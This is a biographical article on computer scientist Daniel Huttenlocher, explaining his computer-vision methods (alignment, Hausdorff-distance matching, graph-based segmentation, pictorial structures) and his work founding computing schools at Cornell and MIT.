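# Daniel Huttenlocher: computer vision researcher and first dean of MIT's computing college

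## Education, early career and the thesis on recognising solid objects

Daniel Huttenlocher is an American computer scientist and the first dean of the MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing. His research field is computer vision, which aims to enable computers to extract information from images, such as which objects are present. Much of his later research in the field concerned matching shapes and dividing images into regions.

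Huttenlocher graduated from the University of Michigan in 1980 with a double major in computer and communication sciences and experimental psychology, according to MIT News' *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing*. At MIT he earned a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science in 1984 and, under the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, a doctorate in computer science in 1988. He joined Cornell University's computer science faculty the same year. Cornell made him dean of its Faculty of Computing and Information Science in 2009 and founding dean of Cornell Tech, its graduate school in New York City, in 2012. He returned to MIT as a dean in 2019.

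Huttenlocher's Cornell post overlapped with 12 years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), an industrial laboratory in California, where he was a researcher and manager until 2000, according to his official biography, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Daniel Huttenlocher*. Grimson, Huttenlocher and Alter (1992), in *Recognizing 3D Objects from 2D Images*, list Xerox, General Electric and Kodak as matching his National Science Foundation grant at Cornell. His work in the PARC years included DigiPaper, a way of representing colour images of documents; Felzenszwalb, in *pff's homepage*, lists a 1999 conference paper on it that he wrote with Huttenlocher and William Rucklidge. By 2015 Huttenlocher held 24 patents in computer vision.

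He left PARC in 2000 to co-found Intelligent Markets, a financial technology company, and stayed involved for six years. He was its chief technology officer, according to the Simons Foundation's short biography, *Daniel Huttenlocher*. WatersTechnology's *MacWilliams Becomes Intelligent CEO* describes the company as selling software and services for managing trades and orders. SunGard Financial Systems later bought it. Institutional Investor's *robo salesman*, an article on automated bond trading, quotes his working definition of artificial intelligence as using machines on problems that people had not thought machines could solve.

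Cornell gave Huttenlocher a Stephen H. Weiss Fellowship and a Faculty of the Year award for his teaching, and in 1993 he was New York State Professor of the Year.

### The problem of the thesis

Huttenlocher's doctoral thesis, *Three-Dimensional Recognition of Solid Objects from a Two-Dimensional Image*, dates from October 1988, according to VisionBib's bibliography *Grimson Object Recognition Papers*. The task was to find a known solid object in a single flat picture. The computer starts with a model, which is a stored description of the object's three-dimensional shape, and the image to search. Programs of the period first reduced both to features. A feature point is a distinctive location, such as a corner or the spot where a curve bends most sharply.

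"Known object" here meant one particular telephone or machine part. Recognising a whole category is much harder. Chairs, for example, come in many forms, and people identify them partly by their purpose, which is hard to define precisely enough for a program, as Alter explained in *Robust and Efficient 3D Recognition by Alignment* (1992), a master's thesis from the same MIT laboratory.

Even a single rigid object is hard for a program to recognise. It looks different from every viewpoint, and other objects may block the view of it. Shadows and wood grain produce corners and lines that aren't part of the object's shape, and the program locates every feature slightly inaccurately.

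In *An Approach To Object Recognition*, Ullman sorted the available methods into three classes. One looked for properties of an object that stay the same from every viewpoint, and another broke the object into parts. He favoured the third, alignment, which works out the change of position that would lay a stored model over the viewed object and then compares the two. Huttenlocher's thesis work turned alignment into a procedure for recognising solid objects.

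Many rival programs also began by matching a few features, but then searched for further matches one at a time, often backtracking when a guess went wrong. Others counted every small match as a vote for a position and chose the position with the most votes. Alter found this extra effort a little peculiar, since a handful of matches already fixes the object's position, up to measurement error. From that position, a program can predict the rest of the object's appearance and check it against the image.

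### Alignment, step by step

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take three feature points from the model and three from the image, and suppose that they correspond.
2. Compute the position, orientation and size at which the three model points would land on the three image points.
3. Apply the same transformation to the whole model, which predicts where all its edges should appear.
4. Compare the predicted edges with the edges in the image. Accept the object if the fit is good enough; otherwise try another pairing.

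Three points are the fewest that work, because the transformation has six unknowns: two for the shift across the picture, three for rotation and one for size. Each image point supplies two coordinates, so three points supply six.

That count assumes a simplified camera model called weak perspective. In a real camera's image, distant parts of an object appear smaller than near parts. Weak perspective projects every point straight onto the image plane along parallel lines, then scales the whole image by one factor. This is a good approximation when the object is shallow compared with its distance from the camera. If a box is 10 centimetres deep and its front face is two metres away, the back face appears about 5 per cent smaller than the front in a real camera's image, but the same size under weak perspective. The model makes the mathematics simpler, and the program does not need the camera's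 focal length.

Alter describes how Huttenlocher and Ullman computed the transformation. They rotated the model so that its three chosen points lay in a plane parallel to the image, and shifted both sets of three points so that the first point of each was at the origin. As long as the three model points do not lie on one line, exactly one 2 × 2 matrix, *L*, maps the other two model points to their matching image points. *L* captures everything about the transformation except depth.

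To recover depth, imagine two arrows in the model's plane, **e**₁ and **e**₂, equally long and at right angles. *L* turns them into flattened arrows **e**₁′ and **e**₂′, which will usually be neither equal nor perpendicular. But the object is rigid, and a change of scale preserves angles and ratios of length. So once the missing depths *c*₁ and *c*₂ go back in, the arrows must again be perpendicular and equal:

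*c*₁*c*₂ = −**e**₁′·**e**₂′ = *k*₁

*c*₁² − *c*₂² = |**e**₂′|² − |**e**₁′|² = *k*₂

Eliminating *c*₂ gives *c*₁⁴ − *k*₂*c*₁² − *k*₁² = 0. This is an ordinary quadratic equation in *c*₁², and the root that can yield a real depth is

*c*₁² = ½(*k*₂ + √(*k*₂² + 4*k*₁²)).

The scale and the full rotation follow from the depths by routine algebra, with no trial and error.

For example, suppose the three model points form a right-angled triangle whose two short sides have length 1. In the image, those sides are still at right angles, but one measures 1 and the other 0.5. Then *k*₁ = 0 and *k*₂ = −0.75, so *c*₁ = 0 and *c*₂ is either +0.87 or −0.87. The triangle has tilted by 60 degrees about the side that still measures 1. The two signs correspond to tilting towards the camera and away from it, which look identical under weak perspective.

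Huttenlocher and Ullman proved that for any three model points that do not lie on a line, the transformation exists and is unique up to a reflection in depth. The three points alone are not enough to tell which reflection is right. The choice usually matters for the rest of the object, because a part that sticks out of the triangle's plane appears in a different place under each reflection, so the program has to check both.

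Because the theorem guarantees a solution, any three points on the model will fit any three points in the image, even a corner of the desk and two specks of shadow. A three-point match is therefore no evidence that the object is there, and all the evidence has to come from step 4.

Huttenlocher and Ullman's program checked the fit by comparing the object's entire edge contours with the edges in the image. Checking a few more points would have taken less computation, but clutter can easily match several corners by chance and is much less likely to match a whole outline.

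In *Recognizing Rigid Objects by Aligning Them with an Image*, Huttenlocher and Ullman (1987) first demonstrated the approach on flat rigid objects at any position, orientation and scale in space, and extended the method to objects that are not flat. They then tested a system for solid objects on highly cluttered scenes in which the objects were partly hidden. These scenes were difficult, but the system only had to recognise flat-sided solids from a small library of models.

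### The cost of trying every triple

Nothing tells the program in advance which three points to pair, so in the worst case it tries them all. Take a modest model with 10 feature points and an image with 30. There are 120 ways to choose three points from 10, and 4,060 ways to choose three from 30. Any two triples can pair up in six orders. That makes

120 × 4,060 × 6 = 2,923,200

possible pairings, each with two reflections to check. At a thousandth of a second per pairing the search would take about 49 minutes. In general the number grows as *m*³*s*³ for *m* model points and *s* image points, so doubling the image points to 60 makes the search more than eight times as long.

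The usual way to shrink the search is grouping, in which an earlier stage of the program collects image features that probably belong to one object, and the search then draws its triples only from within a group. If the 10 model points fall into two groups of five and the 30 image points into six groups of five, there are 12 pairs of groups with 600 pairings each, or 7,200 in all. Alter noted that the groups need not be perfect, since a group from the right object only has to contain three correct points. He also treated grouping as a separate research problem, and alignment's practical speed arguably depended on someone solving it.

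### How small errors grow

Alter's main objection concerned accuracy. The computation treats the three image points as exact, but they always contain some error, which he estimated at typically up to about five pixels. Huttenlocher and Ullman allowed for this by accepting a match anywhere within a fixed-size region around each predicted feature. Alter argued that a fixed size can't be right, because the computation can magnify the error in the three points by very different amounts in different cases.

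He identified two arrangements in which the computed position may be unstable. In one, the three model points lie nearly on a line. In the other, the triangle they form faces the camera squarely. Suppose, in the second case, that one side of the triangle should measure 100 pixels and the program measures 99. Only a tilt can account for the missing pixel, and it takes a tilt of about 8 degrees to shorten a line by 1 per cent. The predicted position of a part that stands 100 pixels out from the triangle then shifts by 14 pixels. If the side is only 20 pixels long, the same one-pixel error implies a tilt of 18 degrees. The grouping programs of the time made this worse because they tended to return points that were close together.

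Huttenlocher took part in this criticism himself. VisionBib lists a memo from May 1988, before the date on his thesis, in which he and the MIT researcher Eric Grimson analysed how sensitive the rival voting methods were to error. In July 1992, he, Grimson and Alter published an error analysis of pose computation from three points, covering both voting and alignment. Alter submitted his thesis two months later.

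Grimson and colleagues generated models and images at random, matched triples of points between them, and calculated how much the result could vary. With errors of up to five pixels, the rotation within the picture plane varied over an average range of about 12 degrees, and one of the two tilts out of that plane over about 45 degrees. Every other point of the model could then fall anywhere in a region averaging 2,165 square pixels, the area of a circle with a radius of about 26 pixels, and a search region that large will often contain some feature by chance.

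Grimson and colleagues also calculated how much clutter alignment could tolerate. In their example, the model had 200 points, half of which had to be matched, and the chance that a given image triple would produce a false match could not exceed one in a hundred. With errors of one pixel, the image can contain about 480 feature points before false matches exceed that limit. The figure drops to 93 at three pixels and 45 at five, which is fewer than many ordinary photographs of a desk would produce.

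Those limits are too pessimistic. The calculation overestimated the regions, a flaw acknowledged in the paper, and it counted only points. Nearly all working alignment systems, including Huttenlocher and Ullman's, checked longer features such as line segments or whole contours. The objection to the fixed search region is harder to answer.

Alter's solution was to compute a separate search region for each predicted point. He moved each of the three image points within a five-pixel circle, recomputed the object's position as they moved, and recorded where a given model point appeared in the image. In a hundred random trials, sampling 25 places on each circle, he found that the recorded positions usually filled a roughly circular area whose size varied greatly from case to case. The program can therefore draw an "uncertainty circle" around each predicted point and search inside it. It can also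 give more weight to a feature found in a small circle, because a large circle is more likely to contain an unrelated feature by chance. Alter used these weights to estimate how likely each three-point guess was to be correct, and ran the slow comparison of full edges only on the guesses that scored well. He calculated that using line segments instead of points would make false matches rare enough for alignment to stay reliable even in substantially cluttered scenes.

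## Matching shapes and dividing images into regions

Alignment bases each guess on three pairs of points, and a small error in those points can misplace the rest of the model. Huttenlocher's next major method, described in *Comparing images using the Hausdorff distance* (Huttenlocher, Klanderman and Rucklidge, 1993), does not require pairing points. It lays the whole model over the image at many positions and measures how far the two sets of points are from coinciding at each one.

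### The Hausdorff distance

The measure is named after Felix Hausdorff, a German mathematician of the early twentieth century. Huttenlocher and his co-authors developed fast ways to compute it for images, and a version that tolerates missing and stray points.

For two finite sets of points, *A* and *B*, the definition starts with a one-way distance. Find the nearest point of *B* to each point of *A*, then keep the largest of those distances:

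*h*(*A*,*B*) = max over *a* in *A* of (min over *b* in *B* of |*a* − *b*|)

The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two one-way distances:

*H*(*A*,*B*) = max(*h*(*A*,*B*), *h*(*B*,*A*))

Suppose a model *A* has points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3), and an image *B* has points at (0,0), (4,1), (0,3) and (10,10). Two of the model's points lie on image points and the third is 1 away from one, so *h*(*A*,*B*) = 1. But the image point (10,10) is about 11.7 from the nearest model point, (4,0), so *h*(*B*,*A*) and *H* are both about 11.7, even though the model fits well.

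This calculation finds each point's nearest neighbour, and two model points may share the same one. Because it doesn't have to determine which image corner corresponds to which model corner, it avoids the search through millions of pairings that alignment can require.

The Hausdorff distance also tolerates small errors in position. Binary correlation, an older technique, counts the model pixels that land exactly on image pixels, so an edge that is one pixel out of place adds nothing to the count. Huttenlocher, Rucklidge and Klanderman (1992) pointed out in *Comparing Images Using the Hausdorff Distance Under Translation* that their measure is based on proximity instead. The same misplaced edge contributes a distance of only one pixel.

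### Searching the positions

Finding nearest neighbours from scratch at every position would be slow. A distance transform, a table of the distance from each pixel to the nearest feature point, avoids this work. Gunilla Borgefors published algorithms for computing such tables in 1986. Huttenlocher's *Tutorial on Distance Transforms for Image Matching* (2004) explains a simple algorithm that sweeps across the image twice.

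For a row of seven pixels with features at the second and sixth, the program writes 0 at the features and infinity everywhere else. Moving right, it replaces each entry with the smaller of its current value and its left neighbour's value plus one, which gives ∞, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1. A sweep to the left does the same with right neighbours and gives the finished table: 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1. In two dimensions, the sweeps also use the neighbours above and below.

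The program builds the table once per image. To test a position, it looks up the entry under each model point and keeps the largest. A model with 200 points needs 200 lookups, however many feature points the image contains. Most of an image usually has nothing to do with the model, so for the reverse distance Huttenlocher and colleagues counted only the image points underneath the model at its current position.

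There are still many positions to test, but the program can skip most of them. If the model moves by five pixels, the distance from any of its points to the nearest image point changes by at most five, so *h* changes by at most five. Suppose the program accepts only matches with *h* of 2 or less, and it tests the centre of a block whose positions are all within 8 pixels of that centre. If *h* is 11 at the centre, it is at least 3 everywhere in the block, so the program can discard the whole block. If it can't rule out a block this way, it divides the block into four and repeats the test on each part.

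This shortcut never loses a valid match. In the worst case it rules out no positions, but Huttenlocher reported that in practice it eliminated the vast majority of them. In *A Multi-Resolution Technique for Comparing Images Using the Hausdorff Distance* (1993), Huttenlocher and Rucklidge kept the guarantee of losing no valid match while also letting the model stretch by different amounts in width and height. In *Locating Objects Using the Hausdorff Distance*, Rucklidge extended the method to flat objects at any tilt, under the same weak-perspective camera model that alignment uses.

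### Ignoring the worst points

The stray point at (10,10) shows why the classical distance works poorly on real photographs, where shadows add points and other objects hide them. The partial distance ranks the point distances from smallest to largest and uses one below the largest. The distances from *B*'s four points to *A* are 0, 0, 1 and 11.7, and the third value, 1, describes the fit much better than 11.7. Users usually set the rank as a fraction. At 0.8, four-fifths of the points must lie within the stated distance, and the rest can be anywhere. In *Approximating the Directed Hausdorff Distance*, Chubet, Parikh and colleagues credit Huttenlocher and his co-authors with introducing the partial distance.

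The ranked version doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from *A* to *C* can't exceed the distance from *A* to *B* plus the distance from *B* to *C*. For example, a bicycle and a tree can each perfectly match part of a picture that shows both, even though they don't resemble each other. This matters little when a program is looking for one model in one image, but it matters more when someone wants to organise a large library of shapes by resemblance, because two shapes can both closely match a third without matching each other.

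In his tutorial, Huttenlocher describes trials of the ranked distance on synthetic scenes where the object's true position was known. The main comparison was with chamfer matching, which adds up all the nearest-point distances instead of selecting one. With 5 per cent clutter and 10 or 15 per cent of the object's outline hidden, the ranked distance at 0.8 gave the best detection rate for a given rate of false alarms. Plain chamfer matching did worst, since a few large distances can also dominate a sum. Capping each distance before adding them up recovered much of the lost performance.

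Comparing the direction of edges as well as their location made a larger difference. In scenes with 5 per cent random contours, matching by location alone worked with only 2 to 5 per cent of the outline hidden, and adding direction raised this to 20 to 25 per cent. Random contours are probably easier to reject than the clutter of a real room, where other objects also have corners and straight sides. In *Analyzing the Probability of a False Alarm for the Hausdorff Distance*, Grimson and Huttenlocher studied mathematically how often false matches occur by chance, as they had earlier for methods that pair features.

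### Segmentation with a graph

Segmentation groups pixels that seem to belong together and, unlike Hausdorff matching, doesn't need a model to look for. Huttenlocher worked on segmentation with Pedro Felzenszwalb, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and they published their full method in 2004.

In *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher built an artificial image that can't be divided correctly by the obvious approach of putting a boundary wherever neighbouring pixels differ by more than a fixed cut-off. The image contains a smooth ramp from dark to light, a uniform area, and a patch of strong random variation. The step between the ramp and the uniform area is smaller than many of the steps inside the patch. A low cut-off breaks the patch into many pieces, and a high one merges the ramp with the uniform area.

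Their method adjusts the cut-off to each region. It treats every pixel as a point in a graph and links it to its eight neighbours. The weight of a link is the difference in brightness between its two pixels. Three quantities then decide whether two regions merge:

- *Int*(*C*), the internal difference of a region *C*, is the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all its pixels.
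- *Dif*(*C*₁,*C*₂) is the weight of the cheapest link between two regions.
- *k*/|*C*| is an allowance, where |*C*| is the number of pixels in the region and *k* is a constant that the user chooses.

The regions merge if

*Dif*(*C*₁,*C*₂) ≤ min(*Int*(*C*₁) + *k*/|*C*₁|, *Int*(*C*₂) + *k*/|*C*₂|).

Small regions need the allowance because a single pixel has an internal difference of zero and could otherwise merge only with an identical neighbour. As a region grows, the allowance shrinks and merging depends more on the region's own variation. A larger *k* tends to produce larger regions, but it doesn't set a minimum size.

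The program starts with every pixel as its own region and goes through the links from smallest weight to largest. For example, a single row of pixels might have brightness 10, 12, 11, 50 and 52. The limit in this table is the right-hand side of the merging rule when the program reaches each link.

| Link | Weight | Limit if *k* = 10 | Limit if *k* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 11 | 1 | 10 | 120 |
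| 10 to 12 | 2 | 6 | 61 |
| 50 to 52 | 2 | 10 | 120 |
| 11 to 50 | 39 | 5.3 | 42 |

With *k* = 10, the first three links cause merges and the last does not, which leaves two regions: 10, 12, 11 and 50, 52. With *k* = 120, the last link also falls within its limit, so all five pixels merge into one region. The result changes from two regions to one at *k* = 111.

### What the method guarantees

Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher proved that the result is, in a precise sense, neither too fine nor too coarse. A segmentation is too fine if two neighbouring regions satisfy the merging rule but remain separate. It is too coarse if its regions could be split further and still have a justified boundary between every pair of neighbours. With *k* = 10, separating the pixel with value 10 from those with values 12 and 11 would be too fine, and joining all five pixels would be too coarse.

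The proof depends largely on the order of the links, which runs from lightest to heaviest. Once a link exceeds a region's limit, every later link must exceed it too, so that region is final. The program can therefore decide by looking only at the current link, and it never has to revise a decision. Several segmentations of one image may meet both conditions, but the program always returns the same one, even when links have equal weight. The guarantee holds only relative to the merging rule, so a region may not coincide with an object such as a van or a face.

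The method is also fast. An image of 320 by 240 pixels has about 306,000 links between neighbours. Sorting *m* links takes time proportional to *m* log *m*, and the merging afterwards takes nearly linear time. The program segmented such an image in a fraction of a second. Normalized cuts, a leading rival that divides the graph by a more global criterion, could take several minutes.

Its main weakness is that *Dif* depends on a single link. If glare makes a white shirt and a wall equally bright at just one pixel along their boundary, *Dif* is close to zero and the two can merge, however sharply they differ along the rest of it.

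Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher acknowledged this problem but argued that it is smaller than it looks, partly because the rule compares the lowest-weight link between regions only with links in the spanning trees, which also have low weights. The natural fix would be to replace the minimum with the median or another quantile. They proved that finding a segmentation that is neither too fine nor too coarse then becomes NP-hard, which means computer scientists generally believe no fast algorithm can solve it in every case. The proof is a good reason to keep the minimum if one wants the exact guarantee, but it doesn't show whether an approximate method using a quantile would do better on ordinary photographs, or how often leaks occur.

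The paper's evidence on quality consists of example images, with no benchmark scores, so a reader can't tell how often the method fails. In a street scene, the program kept an uneven grassy slope in one region and a van in another, despite reflections on the van's paintwork. In a baseball photograph, it joined part of a wall to the grass because the brightness changed slowly between them. It also produced thin, unwanted regions along the edges of clothing, where pixels were halfway between the colours on either side. A second version linked pixels that were close in both colour and position, even if they didn't touch, and gathered most of the scattered red flowers in a garden into one region.

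### Objects as parts and springs

A rigid template is a poor description of a person, whose arms and legs move. Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager had proposed an alternative in 1973, the pictorial structure, which represents an object as parts joined by springs. A face might consist of two eyes, a nose and the corners of a mouth. Each part has a cost *m* for matching the image badly at its location *l*, and each spring has a cost *d* for stretching. The best match minimises the total:

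Σ *m*ᵢ(*l*ᵢ) + Σ *d*ᵢⱼ(*l*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ)

The program can find a face without first finding an eye. It can still locate a blurred eye correctly if the other parts fit well around it.

Researchers made little use of the idea for decades, partly because the minimum was hard to compute. In *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition* (2005), Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher allowed more than 1.5 million combinations of position, angle and apparent length for each part of a human body. Checking every pair of placements for just two connected parts would take more than two trillion comparisons.

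They made the problem manageable with two restrictions. The springs must form a tree, with no closed loops, so the program can work inwards from the outermost parts. The cost of stretching must also grow with the square of the displacement, in suitable coordinates. Distance transforms can then do the rest, in a generalised form that starts from a cost *f* at every location instead of a set of points:

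*D*(*x*) = min over *y* of ((*x* − *y*)² + *f*(*y*))

An eye might occupy any of five places in a row, with mismatch penalties of 8, 6, 1, 7 and 9. The transform gives 5, 2, 1, 2 and 5. Each new number is the lowest total penalty for the eye if its spring is at rest in that place. At the far left, for example, stretching the spring by two places adds a penalty of 4 to the mismatch of 1, for a total of 5, which is lower than the 8 for staying put. The program shifts this table by the eye's usual offset from the nose, adds it to the nose's mismatch penalties, and does the same for the other parts. The lowest entry in the sum locates the nose, and tracing back the choices that produced it locates the other parts.

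Computing the transform directly would still mean comparing every *x* with every *y*, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of locations. A faster method uses the fact that each *y* defines a parabola and *D* is the lower edge of all the parabolas together. A program can trace that edge in one pass, adding each parabola once and removing it at most once, so the time for each spring grows roughly in proportion to the number of locations.

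The two researchers also had the program learn its models, including which parts to connect, from labelled pictures. It scored every possible connection by how predictably the two parts were positioned relative to each other, then chose the best tree of connections with the same minimum-spanning-tree calculation that underlies their segmentation method.

For faces, they labelled 20 photographs and added slightly rotated and rescaled copies. The resulting five-part model found faces in new images in under a second each. It still placed all the parts sensibly when any two were hidden, but failed when three were.

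Bodies were harder to match. The ten-part model learned from ten labelled images and worked on silhouettes, after another program had removed the background. Its scoring could count the same pixels twice when two legs were laid on top of each other. To get round this, the researchers drew 200 likely poses at random and chose the one whose shape best fitted the silhouette, which took about a minute per image. The method could handle noisy silhouettes and some missing areas, but it could miss an arm held against the torso. The researchers again showed example images but gave no overall success rate.

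Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures* (2000), the earlier conference version of this work, used simple models of a person and a car. It won the 2010 Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, for their influence ten years on. The IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's official list, *Longuet-Higgins Prize*, shows two winners that year. Felzenszwalb won again in 2018 for a paper on a part-based detector he had designed with David McAllester and Deva Ramanan, as Brown University reported in *Pedro Felzenszwalb Wins Longuet-Higgins Prize* (2018). Huttenlocher did not co-write that paper.

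### Later use

The segmentation method was used early on to search large image databases, and later to select which parts of an image an object detector should examine. Selective search, which Jasper Uijlings and colleagues published in 2013, began with Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's regions and merged similar neighbours to propose boxes that might contain an object. R-CNN, an influential 2014 detector, ran a neural network on about 2,000 such boxes per image. Its successors were trained to propose their own boxes, so the segmentation method is now rarely used for this purpose.

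Learned networks now also do most segmentation that aims to name what each pixel shows. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's program can separate a van from a road but cannot identify either. A network trained on labelled images can mark every pixel as "van" or "road", and can keep a two-coloured van whole. The paper that established fully convolutional networks for this task won the Longuet-Higgins Prize in 2025. The older method still has the advantage of needing no training data, and Felzenszwalb offers the C++ code to anyone in *Graph Based Image Segmentation*.

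In medical imaging, the Hausdorff distance has outlasted the kind of matching Huttenlocher adapted it for. Yaghoubi Suraki (2024), in *Automatic Brain Tumor Segmentation Using Deep Learning Methods*, trained a network to outline tumours in scans from BraTS, a public brain-tumour challenge. He reported a Dice score of 0.92 for whole tumours, where 1 means perfect overlap with the experts' marking. But a high Dice score can hide a serious error, because a network that outlines a tumour perfectly and also marks a speck on the far side of the brain would have an almost perfect Dice score and a very large Hausdorff distance.

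BraTS organisers have therefore scored entries on both measures, usually taking the Hausdorff distance at its 95th percentile so that a few stray pixels don't determine the result. This is the ranking idea from 1993, and it has the same drawback that a small enough speck isn't penalised. The fast search over positions isn't needed, because the network's outline and the expert's already lie on the same scan.

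## Building computing schools at Cornell and MIT

Huttenlocher helped build three computing units, two at Cornell and one at MIT, that work with the whole university on teaching and research. Many fields, including medicine, have come to depend on computing, and universities have had to decide whether to keep it in one department, whose members judge each other's work, or create a wider unit like these.

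### Cornell's faculty without students

Cornell founded its computer science department in 1965 and later offered the major through both its College of Engineering and its College of Arts and Sciences. In 1998 and 1999 Huttenlocher chaired a task force that led to the Faculty of Computing and Information Science (CIS), according to the MacArthur Foundation, a grant-making charity whose board he later joined. Like a college, CIS had a dean, but students still enrolled in Cornell's existing colleges, and CIS professors also held appointments elsewhere in the university.

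Robert Constable, a Cornell computer scientist, was the main advocate of this design. He thought every part of the university would need help with computing. He became the first dean in 1999. Cornell's provost later credited him with both the idea and its execution, so Huttenlocher's task force probably did more to refine the plan than to originate it.

Cornell also moved the administration of the computer science department from Engineering to CIS, and professors were still arguing about the move three years later. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Computer Science Dept. Controversy Forces Change* (2002), Charles Van Loan, the department's director of undergraduate studies, argued that it would struggle to follow new trends from inside a traditional college. Many professors elsewhere wanted the department back in Engineering. J. Robert Cooke, the dean of the university faculty, called the dispute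 a struggle for political power and money. Philip Lewis, the dean of Arts and Sciences, worried about how a department run by itself would handle appointments and promotions, which a college normally checks against the standards of its other departments.

Later that year Cornell placed the computer science professors in both Engineering and CIS. MIT would choose much the same compromise in 2020.

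Huttenlocher succeeded Constable in 2009. CIS had taken in the statistics department four years earlier, and MIT News credits Huttenlocher with bringing statistics and computing closer together. He also led the development of Gates Hall, a 100,000-square-foot building that brought computer science and information science into the same space. Its plans included laboratories where teams from several departments could work together on a problem.

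Huttenlocher justified this mixture in The Cornell Daily Sun's *University Selects Thom Mayne as Gates Hall Architect* (2010) by saying that software has to be useful to people, so designing it is at least as much a social problem as an engineering one. The building cost $60 million, including $25 million from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and he said Cornell would take on no extra debt for it. Associated Press' *Bill Gates dedicates new building at Cornell U* (2014) reports that Bill Gates opened it in October 2014. By then Huttenlocher had handed CIS over to Haym Hirsh, whose appointment The Cornell Daily Sun reported in *Cornell Taps New Computing and Information Science Dean* (2013).

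By 2022 about 2,000 students were majoring in CIS subjects, and 76 per cent of Cornell's undergraduates were taking at least one CIS course. Those numbers fit Constable's prediction, but it is unclear how much of the enrollment was due to the structure rather than the general rise in demand for computing. Cornell turned CIS into a college in December 2020, after a gift of more than $100 million from Ann Bowers, a former Intel and Apple executive. Undergraduates still enter through the other colleges.

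### Cornell Tech: starting from an empty site

In 2010 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, launched a competition to build an applied sciences campus in the city. The city received seven formal proposals and in 2011 chose a joint bid from Cornell and the Technion, an Israeli university of science and technology. Cornell appointed Huttenlocher as founding dean in February 2012. In DNAinfo's *Daniel Huttenlocher Named Head of New Cornell Tech Campus* (2012), he described the project as "a startup within a university" and said it would focus on turning academic research into commercial technology.

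Construction began in 2014 on a 12-acre site on Roosevelt Island, between Manhattan and Queens, and the first three buildings opened in 2017. Huttenlocher hired professors of law, management and design alongside computer scientists and engineers. The school combined computing with fields such as finance, media, health care and urban planning, created several new degrees, and built links with companies, investors, charities and government agencies.

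CIS had to connect existing departments that had interests to defend. Cornell Tech could choose its mix of people from the start, which probably made a broad structure easier to set up. It still didn't replace Cornell's computer science department, which had 62 full-time professors in 2022, 13 in New York City and 49 in Ithaca. When Huttenlocher left in 2019, Greg Morrisett, who had been running CIS, succeeded him.

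### MIT's billion-dollar answer

Around the time MIT set up its computing college, roughly 40 per cent of its undergraduates were majoring in computer science or in a programme that combined it with another subject. In a letter published by MIT News, Provost Martin Schmidt told the faculty that the growth in student interest had concerned the administration for some time. Departments had responded by adding joint majors, but he thought a shared structure could do more.

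MIT announced the Schwarzman College of Computing in October 2018 as a $1 billion commitment, including $350 million from Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman of the investment firm Blackstone. MIT (2018) told its community that the college's 50 new faculty posts would nearly double MIT's academic capability in computing, and that creating the college was its most profound restructuring since the early 1950s. Schmidt described the college to The Tech (2018), MIT's student newspaper, as a "school plus the connective tissue" between disciplines.

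MIT named Huttenlocher dean in February 2019, and he started in August. He set out three aims in an interview for The Tech's article *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean*. He wanted to develop the computing fields themselves, whose boundaries he thought were as unsettled as those of engineering had been when MIT was founded in the nineteenth century. He also wanted to build computing into other disciplines, and to keep the college's attention on how computing and AI affect society. He said the last aim would require work with people outside universities.

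He saw a tension between the first two. Every academic discipline has to preserve its depth, as judged by specialists, but many other fields now need computing too. For example, a professor who uses machine learning to study ocean currents might do valuable work that few computer scientists regard as an advance in computer science. Huttenlocher said his years at Cornell had taught him to be explicit about objectives and where they might conflict.

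### The objections of 2019

Before the college opened, a group of students, professors and alumni condemned MIT's decision to accept Schwarzman's money. They cited his role as an adviser to President Donald Trump, his ties to the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, and Blackstone's opposition to an affordable-housing bill in California. Blackstone replied that the responsible development of AI was a pressing challenge and should transcend politics, but this didn't address the objection to Schwarzman as the donor.

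Critics also wanted MIT to cancel the three-day launch event that February. The speakers included Schwarzman and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the critics thought celebrating either man was incompatible with the college's stated emphasis on ethics. MIT held the event, and protesters gathered to oppose it.

Some students objected to the project itself. One asked why the money wasn't going to climate research, urban planning, economics or political science, and others found the approach too top-down. When MIT announced the college, it said it had consulted faculty leaders in every department. It later set up five working groups of professors, staff and students, whose conclusions appeared in August 2019, as reported in The Tech's *College of Computing Task Force working group final reports available* (2019). The groups could influence how the college would work, but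 MIT had already decided to create it and had accepted the gift.

Some people also feared that computing would absorb other departments. Huttenlocher told The Tech that he expected computing to become more like mathematics, which many fields use in different ways. Asu Ozdaglar, who co-chaired the working group on structure, told a campus forum that the college should build "bidirectional bridges" so that other disciplines would also influence computing (The Tech, 2019).

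Physics and economics have used mathematics heavily for generations and remain separate subjects, so the comparison with mathematics is somewhat reassuring. But a field can keep its own department and still change a great deal if its students spend more time on computing and its new posts go to people who use it. How much computing would change other fields therefore depended largely on who would control courses and appointments.

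### Who reports to whom

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's initial plan, *Organizational Structure* (2020), left control largely with the departments, which would keep authority over their classes and degrees while the college coordinated teaching and research between them. MIT has since marked the plan as superseded, so some of its procedures may have changed.

The current organisation chart from MIT shows which units the dean oversees alone and which he shares. These are the main ones:

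| Unit | Work | Also reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) | Teaching and research in both subjects | Dean of engineering |
| Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS) | Statistics, data science and technology policy | Dean of engineering |
| Operations Research Center | Mathematical methods for making decisions | Dean of the Sloan School of Management |
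| Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) | Computing and AI research | No other dean |
| Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems | Research on information and decision systems | No other dean |
| Center for Computational Science and Engineering | Simulation and numerical computing | No other dean |
| Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence | Research on intelligence in brains and machines | No other dean |

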